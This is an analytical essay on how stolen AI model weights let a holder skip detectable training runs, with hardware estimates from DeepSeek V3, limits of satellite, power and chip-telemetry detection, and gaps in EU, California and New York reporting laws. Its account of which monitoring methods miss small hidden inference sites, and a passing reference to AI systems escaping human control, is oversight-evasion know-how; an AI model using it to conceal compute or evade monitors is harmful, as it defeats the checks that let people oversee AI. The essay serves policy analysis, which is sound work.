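# Stolen AI model weights and the schemes that watch for large training runs

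## What a stolen model lets its holder skip

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Producing the file is far harder. For the most advanced models, it takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. An effort that large is hard to hide, so regulators, inspectors or a rival state's intelligence service can notice it and respond. Many laws, draft treaties and inspection schemes rely on this, as does at least one doctrine of deterrence between states.

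A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without doing the work of developing it. How much this weakens a monitoring scheme depends on which part of that work the scheme tracks.

### Training, post-training and inference

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large set of numeric values arranged in a certain structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts these values, called weights, by small amounts to improve the output. The developer then usually adds post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse certain requests. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce outputs from inputs, and the weights stay fixed while it runs.

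These stages differ greatly in how much computation they need. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put post-training at around 1% of the computation of the main run, with about 14% as the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that such small additions can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training would. The 1% figure dates from before developers began spending heavily on teaching models to reason. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) guessed that inference with a single copy of a model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Most of the world's AI computing nonetheless goes to inference, because so many people use the models.

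These proportions favor a thief, because the stolen file already contains the results of the main run and the developer's post-training. The thief has to pay only for inference and any small amount of further post-training they want, for instance to remove the refusals.

### Why regulators watch compute

Sastry and colleagues argue at length for governing AI through "compute", which means computing power or the total amount of it that a job uses. A developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are out anyone can copy them for almost nothing. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may supervise it. Chips are physical objects, so a chip that one firm is using is unavailable to others, and an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies make them. When the paper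 appeared, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip.

The paper also rates the ingredients of AI on how easy they are to detect, withhold and measure, and on how concentrated their supply is. Compute scores high on all four, but the trained model scores low on detectability.

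None of this would matter if compute said little about what a model can do. But researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, by which a model's measured performance improves as its training compute grows. A developer can also estimate the figure before the run starts, which is not true of a test score. Heim and Koessler still want regulators to use it only as a first filter, since compute is a crude proxy for risk. The AI researcher Sara Hooker has gone further and argued that the link is becoming unpredictable, with small models often beating larger ones. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with the same short title as Heim and Koessler's paper, concede that better algorithms erode any fixed number, and propose to keep moving the number. (Lennart Heim is an author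 of all three works, so their agreement counts for less than it might seem to.)

Sastry and colleagues expect regulators to monitor how people use models, but doubt that this would be enough. Individual copies run on little hardware, and hackers or insiders could steal even a model whose developer never published it. Sastry and colleagues therefore want oversight to begin during development. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the possibility of theft a reason for watching training runs, and after a theft the only training run to watch is the victim's. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to inspect chips for forbidden training runs. He acknowledges that once a model exists, its weights may "be copied undetectably", and leaves that problem outside the scope of the design.

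### The size of a run

The usual measure of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The European Commission (2025) gives the formula in its guidelines for companies that have to work out whether the EU's AI Act covers their models:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the result of an earlier step. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range of utilisation for language models.

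A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set 10^26 FLOP as the size at which developers had to report a training run. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and runs at about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a 10^26 FLOP run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. On 100,000 H100s, that is roughly 700 hours, or 29 days. The total falls to 47 million chip-hours at 60% utilisation and rises to 140 million at 20%.

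Clusters of this size have existed since July 2024, when xAI had the first with 100,000 H100s, in Memphis. The AI Act's own threshold for its stricter duties is a tenth as high, at 10^25 FLOP, and the same cluster would pass it in three days. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s. At the same assumed 40% utilization, that would take 68 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues regard as typical.

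### What a large run exposes

The traces begin long before the chips start work. In Erben and colleagues' timeline, a developer plans the infrastructure three to twelve months before the main run and does small experiments in the last weeks before it. An attentive outsider could therefore have most of a year's warning. Below are the main traces of a 10^26 run and what happens to each when someone steals the weights instead.

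- **Chip purchases.** Somebody has to buy 100,000 chips from a handful of sellers. Meta announced its own purchase of 350,000 H100s, and a regulator could oblige sellers to disclose large orders. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather follow chips from the factory onwards than hunt for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow. A thief needs chips as well, but dozens will do for one copy.
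- **Power.** Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a machine with eight H100s. For 100,000 chips that makes about 128 megawatts, before cooling and networking. Four such machines, enough for a copy that needs 32 chips, draw about 41 kilowatts.
- **Buildings.** The research group behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* follows the largest sites through satellite images and public permits. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the biggest go from empty land to operation in under two years, so there is plenty to photograph. A determined state might build underground, at extra cost. A thief can use a server room that is already there.
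- **Cloud contracts.** Most developers rent their chips. The cloud company knows from its billing records which customer has tens of thousands of linked chips and for how long, and Erben and colleagues would count that as evidence of a large run. A customer who rents a few machines to run a stolen model looks much like any other customer.
- **Staff.** At 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, so a run needs people to keep it going, besides the researchers who designed it. Any of them might talk. The thief needs engineers who can get an unfamiliar model working, which is a smaller team and, in an intelligence agency, one with practice in keeping quiet.

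So the thief still needs some resources in every category, but only on the same scale as thousands of lawful users. Serving the model to a large public, or running very many copies at once, would again take a large data centre. Whether the operation is small or large, there is no long build-up to a training run to give warning.

### Other ways to avoid the run

Stolen weights are one of four ways to acquire a capability without having done comparable work, and the other three leave different traces.

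A spy may take methods instead of weights, such as algorithms, code or the recipe for the data. The recipient still has to train a model, so there is a training run to detect. It may be smaller than outsiders would expect for a model of that quality, because better methods get more out of each operation and the recipient skips the experiments that failed. The Commission's counting rules leave out exploratory research that only produces lessons for the researchers, so a developer who stole those lessons could declare the same compute figure as one who did the research.

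Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It also requires a training run, but someone else has already done the expensive training of the original model, and the Commission does not count that training towards the new model's total. Unlike using a copied file, distillation requires sending a great many questions to the victim's own service, where the victim may notice them. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

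Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone who downloads them, like a thief, needs hardware only for inference, not for a training run. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, say that China's embrace of such models is closing its gap with the United States. Because the weights are public, however, any government can download the same file, test it, and assume that its rivals have done so too.

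### Thefts that nobody knows about

That last difference matters because governments can use compute to judge one another. Sastry and colleagues suggest estimating a state's AI capabilities from its chips and data centres, with satellite images as one source. The estimate assumes that compute predicts how capable a model is, and that the compute an actor owns indicates what sort of model it has. The first assumption still holds after a theft, but the second fails because the thief may have a model it lacked the compute to train.

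If the theft is known, observers can easily correct their estimate of the thief's capability. Instead of reasoning from the thief's data centres, they assume it has a model as good as the victim's was on the day of the copy. If nobody knows about the theft, the estimate stays too low, and counting chips won't correct it. In a third case, which is probably common, the victim finds out and tells only its own government. That government can then correct its estimate, but its allies and treaty partners still underestimate the thief.

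In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticise Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They point out that theft could keep China competitive with the United States even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter defending MAIM replied beneath the essay that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does narrow the gap, but if it is secret, only the thief can be reassured by that, and the state that lost the weights will keep acting as though its lead were intact.

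A model's performance may still reveal a secret theft. Erben and colleagues describe using scaling laws to estimate, from a model's test scores, the compute that went into it. A model far better than its owner's chips could have produced would stand out. But the check works only if outsiders can test the model, which they can't do if an agency keeps its copy for internal use. A high score alone also can't distinguish stolen weights from stolen methods, distillation or an honest discovery.

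Theft of model weights raises three questions for any scheme that relies on seeing the training run. What do its officials or inspectors observe? What does the theft remove from their view? And what can they still see, whether in the thief's hardware or conduct, or on the victim's side?

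## How much hardware a stolen model needs, and who could see it

Few developers have published both what a model took to train and what it takes to serve. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both for its V3 model in the winter of 2024–25. It also released the weights, so many outsiders have run the model on their own hardware, much as a thief would have to.

### Training the model and serving it

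The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, or weights. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to just under 57 days on the whole cluster. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

DeepSeek later described its serving system in a public software collection, the *open infra index*, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures for one day at the end of February 2025. V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same design, together occupied an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips. At the peak they occupied 278 machines, or 2,224 chips. That day they took in 608 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and produced 168 billion.

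So DeepSeek needed about as many chips to serve the public as to train the model. At that rate, the service used as many chip-hours every 64 days as the training run had used in total. At night, when demand was low, DeepSeek moved some of the machines to research and training.

How much hardware a thief saves therefore depends on how the thief wants to use the model. Serving it to a mass public would still take a cluster about as large as the one that trained it, although the thief skips the two months of training. A single copy running on 16 chips would take 20 years to use as many chip-hours as the training did.

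### What sets the number of chips

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that use them. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. A machine with eight H800s has 640 gigabytes, so the practical minimum is two machines, or 16 chips. Using chips with more memory reduces the number needed, since eight H200s have over 1,100 gigabytes in total. Rounding each weight to half a byte also reduces it, and vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* includes instructions for serving a version of this kind on four Nvidia chips. The chips don't have to be Nvidia's. vLLM's *DeepSeek-R1*, a Chinese-language guide, specifies 16 Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes each.

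A cybersecurity director quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives higher minimums for a frontier-capable system, with eight to 16 chips for standard designs and 72 or more for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parts to process each token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model but runs on far fewer than 72 chips, so that figure probably describes larger models or serving many users efficiently.

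After memory comes arithmetic. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and each of them costs one multiplication and one addition, which makes 74 billion operations per token. An H800 can do almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so on paper one chip could produce about 26,700 tokens per second. In practice DeepSeek got about 1,850 from each chip that was generating text, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). (Training takes about three times as many operations per token. For V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens that comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the AI Act's threshold.)

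The gap between 26,700 and 1,850 comes mostly from the time chips spend reading weights from memory. They have to do this to generate a token, and it usually takes longer than the arithmetic. But if the chips process many users' requests together, as a batch, one reading of the weights serves them all. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In theory the rack reads all 500 gigabytes of weights in just under a millisecond, whether it has one user or several hundred. Its total output keeps rising until about 870 users share it if each request has 8,000 tokens of input, or about 130 users if each has 25,000.

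DeepSeek runs its service on large groups of chips for this reason, with 32 chips to read input and 144 to write output. A thief running one copy for a dozen users would leave most of the chips' capacity idle, but an intelligence agency may not mind the waste.

Because memory matters so much, chips that are poor for training can be decent for inference. Nvidia's H20 has only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, but LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second from each eight-chip H20 machine, compared with DeepSeek's 14,800 on H800s. The tests used different lengths of text, so the comparison is rough.

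Skill doesn't seem to be much of a barrier either. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), outside engineers used 96 H100s to match the performance of DeepSeek's serving system about two months after DeepSeek described it. They had DeepSeek's papers and some of its code, so someone who stole only the weights of a closed model would have a harder time.

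### Three scales of use

The hardware needed is proportional to the amount of work. The estimates below assume a stolen model the size of V3 running on H800-class chips, and use Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip machine.

A small team needs one copy, which means 16 chips and about 20 kilowatts.

The middle scale is 3,000 AI agents, each writing 20 tokens per second around the clock, about the speed that DeepSeek's users got. Each agent would produce 1.7 million tokens a day, a reasonable workload given that Epoch AI puts heavy use by employees at Meta and Apple at roughly one to five million output tokens per person per day. Together the agents would write 60,000 tokens per second. DeepSeek's fleet averaged 1,072 output tokens per second per chip, counting the chips that were reading input, so 56 chips would be enough if the agents used the model as chat users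 do.

An agent's requests are long because it carries a record of its task from step to step. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input. The figure drops to 6 billion at 25,000 tokens of input and 500 million at 128,000. In the same proportions, the 56 chips would rise to about 190 at 25,000 tokens and 2,200 at 128,000. The last number is probably too high, since agents reread much of the same text and the operator can store the results of the first reading, as DeepSeek did for 56% of its input.

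DeepSeek's fleet is the example here of a mass public service, though it is small by present standards. Google says it handles 1.2 billion tokens per second across its platforms, about 130 times DeepSeek's traffic on that day in 2025. At DeepSeek's efficiency, handling that volume with a V3-sized model would take about 240,000 chips.

For comparison, the largest AI data centre now operating is the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

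| Use of the stolen model | Chips | Power of the machines | Share of New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for a small team | 16 | 0.02 MW | 0.002% |
| 3,000 agents working all day | 56 to 2,200 | 0.07 to 2.8 MW | 0.007% to 0.3% |
| Public service like DeepSeek's in early 2025 | 1,814 (peak 2,224) | 2.3 MW (peak 2.8) | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Public service with Google's traffic in 2026 | about 240,000 | about 310 MW | 30% |

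The weakest assumption here is the model's size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, which may be much larger than V3. A model ten times as large in every respect would need roughly ten times the hardware, or about 160 chips for the small team and 23 megawatts of power for a service like DeepSeek's.

Newer chips, however, have gained more in inference speed than in computing power. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 GB200 vs H100*, a benchmark of the same model at the same speed per user, a GB200 generated 6,310 tokens per second and an H100 554, a larger gap than the difference in computing power alone would explain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's stock of chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A limit on computing power, written in H100-equivalents, therefore allows more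 inference every year.

### What outsiders could detect

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility can get before each method of finding it fails. Satellite detection fails below around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because of how smaller sites are cooled. Cooling towers are economical only above five to ten megawatts, and they look out of place on a small building. A one-megawatt site uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. An automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the analysis also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

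By that standard, satellite analysts would miss everything in the table except a service of Google's size. They would also have missed the cluster that trained V3, at about 2.6 megawatts, so stealing V3 instead of training it would have made no difference to what they saw. But a thief who steals a model trained on 100,000 chips avoids needing a 128-megawatt site that analysts could hardly overlook.

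The small team's 16 chips leave almost no trace. Even 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and their 100 kilowatts are lost among millions of American businesses with similar electricity use. Sales records help little. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, research by Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner, and they reckon that after further tracing about a million would remain unaccounted for. If the team works on an internal network, there is no outside traffic to analyse either. That leaves people: a member of the team who talks, or a spy. (Sixteen H100s is also the size at which a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would begin to monitor a cluster.)

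Three thousand agents are a little easier to notice, mainly because of what they do. At the upper end of the range, the site draws as much power as a large industrial customer, and a utility willing to share its records could put it on a list of places to check. But there may be tens of thousands of data centres of that size or smaller. A recent purchase of 2,000 chips might stand out in sales records if the buyer had no obvious use for them, but not if the buyer already ran a cloud business. *Signals in the Noise*, which concerns AI systems that have escaped human control, argues that investigators should look at network traffic and the use of online tools instead of hardware. This approach also suits a thief's agents if they browse, break into systems or write to people. Agents that do research on a closed network, including the large fleets of AI researchers that worry the proponents of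 MAIM, would show none of these signs.

A thief can't hide a public service in the same way, since strangers have to be able to reach it. Its network address, customers and advertising all reveal it, regardless of what satellites can see. The victim could also open an account and compare the service's answers with those of its own model. This is the only remote check that tests the model itself, but a close match might come from distillation rather than stolen weights. Few thieves would run a public service unless they felt safe from the consequences.

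None of the other methods distinguishes a stolen model from a lawful one, however large the site. Epoch AI now covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Its *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the power, the computing capacity (equal to about 199,000 H100s) and the four types of Google chip in use at one site in Nebraska, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. Epoch AI concedes, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even with a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". Outsiders who can't be sure who uses a site can't tell which model is loaded there.

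An insider might know where the weights came from and could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of its six layers of verification. These work less well against a small operation, where fewer people know the secret and those who do are more loyal. Baker and colleagues also designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes the small team and most versions of the 3,000 agents.

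### Telling training from inference

An inspector or cloud company that can put instruments on the chips learns more. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 test runs on nine kinds of chip, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power draw of a single H200, which an observer can measure without trusting the chip's own reports. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

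Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power drawn by a whole facility. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference lacks this rhythm because the mix of requests changes at every step. The method caught at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false alarm rate on simulated data, but it has not been tested in a real data centre. Accuracy falls in all three studies when the operator knows about the monitoring and tries to defeat it.

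Even a perfect classifier of this sort would be of little use against stolen weights. Rahman and Tajdari try to detect whether a chip is training. Kimpson and colleagues treat inference as the innocent activity that the operator has declared, so detecting it should not raise an alarm. A thief who runs a stolen model is doing inference, which the classifier would correctly identify and ignore. Further training might set it off. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, less than a day on 256 chips, and a meter could in principle detect that. But the meter would have to be in place already, and nobody can install one in a server room they don't know about.

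There are hints that instruments could go further and recognise the model. Rahman and Tajdari mention WAVE, a method that tells families of inference work apart with 87% to 93% accuracy but makes the work take at least 13 times as long. They also cite an experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. An inspector who knew the structure of the victim's model might look for it this way, but the victim would have to share the design and the inspector would have to be standing next to the right machine.

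*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart, and that models benefit increasingly from extra computation while they run. These changes would give regulators reason to watch inference as closely as training. Scher and Thiergart consider that difficult even for lawful models, because the monitors have to know about every copy.

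## Reporting laws triggered by training compute

Three laws impose duties on developers based on how much computation went into a model. The general-purpose model rules in the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three, officials learn about a large training run because the developer has to tell them, not through satellites or power meters, so the effect of a theft depends on who has that duty.

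### The model is covered but its holder is not

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to this threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or after learning that it will. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, which they can do because they allocate their chips in advance. The Commission should therefore hear about a law-abiding developer's model before training is finished.

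The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This route doesn't depend on a training run, so it looks better suited to a stolen model. But the duties still fall on the provider, which the Act defines as a body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a "frontier developer" solely by training, as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

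New York started with different definitions and then adopted California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new definition of a frontier model is almost word for word California's. The amendment also removed a clause covering models distilled from a frontier model.

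A stolen copy is still a frontier model under both states' laws, because theft does not change how much compute was used to train it. The thief, who has not trained a model, does not become a frontier developer.

### A foreign intelligence agency

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency copies a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and runs it for its own analysts. Under the AI Act, a public authority can be a provider, so the agency is not exempt merely because it belongs to a state. The agency is not selling the model, but the European Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, including use that affects the rights of people in the Union. Using the model to read Europeans' email might qualify. However, the agency did not develop the model, and the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security.

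The agency might conceivably become a provider by training the model further. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

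A third of this model's original training compute is 10^26 FLOP. The agency could use nearly ten times the compute at which a developer training from scratch must notify the European Commission, and the compute test still would not make it a provider. Ordinary post-training uses far less than a third of the original run's compute. DeepSeek's took about 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, as may be true of a thief, the guidelines set the threshold for models with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, which is roughly what DeepSeek used to train V3.

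Removing a model's refusals takes little computation but could change its systemic risk substantially, so an official could argue that the agency had become a provider even if the change did not meet the compute test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The spy agency has no duties under California's law because it is not a frontier developer. New York's law excludes it for the same reason and for a second one. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's text of the amendment, defines a "person" as an individual, a business or some other nongovernmental body, which leaves out a government agency. Even if a law did require the agency to file a form, it would not comply.

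### A company that buys access in good faith

The second case matters more in practice, because a company that intends to obey the law would comply with a duty if it had one. Suppose a foreign reseller presents a strong stolen model as its own work and sells a software company cheap access to it.

If the company only uses the model, say to write code, none of the three laws makes it responsible for the model's origin. New York's comes closest, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. A court would probably apply the penalty only to large frontier developers, because the same section requires only them to file the statement. Read alone, though, the penalty's wording would also cover a company running a stolen copy on a server in Manhattan.

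The laws are less clear about fine-tuning. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. Both states add later training to the original run when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". On the natural reading, a company that adds a little training to someone else's enormous run has not used 10^26 operations itself.

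In Europe, the answer depends on what the company sells. If it builds the model into a product for the EU market, the European Commission would normally treat the supplier as the provider. But if the supplier has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the company that brings the product to market becomes the provider. It might then have to tell the Commission how much compute was used to train the model, even though it knows nothing about the training.

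The reseller is also hard to fit into the Act. It has developed nothing, so strictly speaking it is not a provider. And if the victim already sells the model in Europe, the reseller's offer may not be the "first making available" that counts as placing a model on the market. The definitions were written for firms that are truthful about who built a model, though the Commission would probably not accept either argument from a firm that claims to have built the model itself.

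Still, selling the model creates some evidence. A provider has to give technical documentation to companies that build on its model, and a provider based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there. A reseller posing as the developer would have to forge the documents and find a willing representative. A buyer might also wonder why a model of this quality came from a firm that had published no transparency report in California. These are reasons for a careful buyer to ask where the weights came from, though none of the laws requires it. The intelligence agency leaves no such evidence, because it has no customers.

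### What the victim has to protect and report

The company that trained the model has duties before and after a theft. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must maintain an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main training run, so the duty covers unreleased weights.

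SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum standard of security. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes "storage", so badly protected weights can themselves be such a risk, and California protects employees who report such risks. New York copied the framework requirement but, according to Cooley, dropped its own protections for whistleblowers at AI developers.

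In both states, unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer whose best model is stolen by a foreign government need not report the theft under either law if nobody has been hurt. The shorter, 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury does not change this, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If a stolen model caused more than a billion dollars of damage, the developer might have to report it under a separate heading, for harm from a catastrophic risk.

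An early text of RAISE from the New York State Legislature was broader. It listed theft of weights as a reportable safety incident even if it injured no one, as long as it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The version that passed in June 2025 kept theft on the list, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment adopted California's condition instead.

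The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would reverse that change. It would make developers report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours even if no harm followed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary cross-posted from the Canary Institute.

| Rule | Theft that the developer has to report | Deadline |
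|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One leading to serious harm, such as a death or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Exfiltration of weights, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after becoming aware |
| SB 53 | One that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE, early 2025 text | One that shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours after learning of it |
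| RAISE, as amended | One that results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after determining it, or having reason to believe it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any unauthorised access to weights | 72 hours |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the Act puts some pressure on providers to follow it. The text of the Act in EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models* allows providers to rely on such a code to show that they comply. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a European standard has to demonstrate some other adequate means of compliance.

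The FRONTIER Act would also displace the transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules in SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law, SB 315. On theft of weights, the federal bill is stricter than the two state laws discussed here, although people usually discuss federal pre-emption as a threat to state protections. Other proposals would pre-empt state law too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws. In mid-September, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. None of this was settled by then, and the state laws stand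 until Congress or the courts intervene.

### When nobody notices the theft

Every deadline in the table starts when the developer learns of a reportable event. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original files in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. If it never finds out, no deadline starts, and it may still comply fully with the reporting rules.

In California and New York, somebody must also be hurt, and the injury traced to the stolen copy, before a theft has to be reported. That is most likely if the thief is a reckless criminal and least likely if it is an intelligence agency that uses the model quietly for analysis. The FRONTIER Act would remove the need for an injury, but somebody would still have to discover the theft. The Act's reporting office could not investigate, because the bill gives it no power to demand documents or testimony. Requiring developers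 to log access to weights and watch for large outgoing transfers would do more to uncover a secret theft than shortening the reporting deadline.

Even a reported theft may not become widely known. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Its officials may share the reports with the federal government, and from 2027 they must publish an anonymised yearly summary. An allied government trying to work out which countries have frontier models would learn little from the summary.

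### Two earlier American rules about weights

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, dealt more directly with the weights. It told the Commerce Department to make companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP report their training plans, their safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and digital measures protected them. The government would learn from these reports which companies lawfully held a copy and where security looked weak. It would not learn about unlawful copies, because developers could report only the holders they knew of.

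The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report it. This applied whether or not they had trained a model, so in principle a thief in the United States might have had to report. But the initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at the speed used earlier, and running one copy of a stolen model takes a few dozen chips. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

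The AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued that same month, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from certain allied countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

This is the only rule discussed here that the theft itself could have broken, because sending the weights abroad without a licence would have been an illegal export. American export law also forbids people to buy or use an item they know was exported illegally. A company that knowingly bought access to stolen weights might therefore have broken the law, though a company deceived by a reseller would not have. The rule would have given prosecutors another charge and developers another reason to guard their weights, but customs officers cannot see a file crossing a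 border. The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies would have had to comply.

### The case for leaving spies to others

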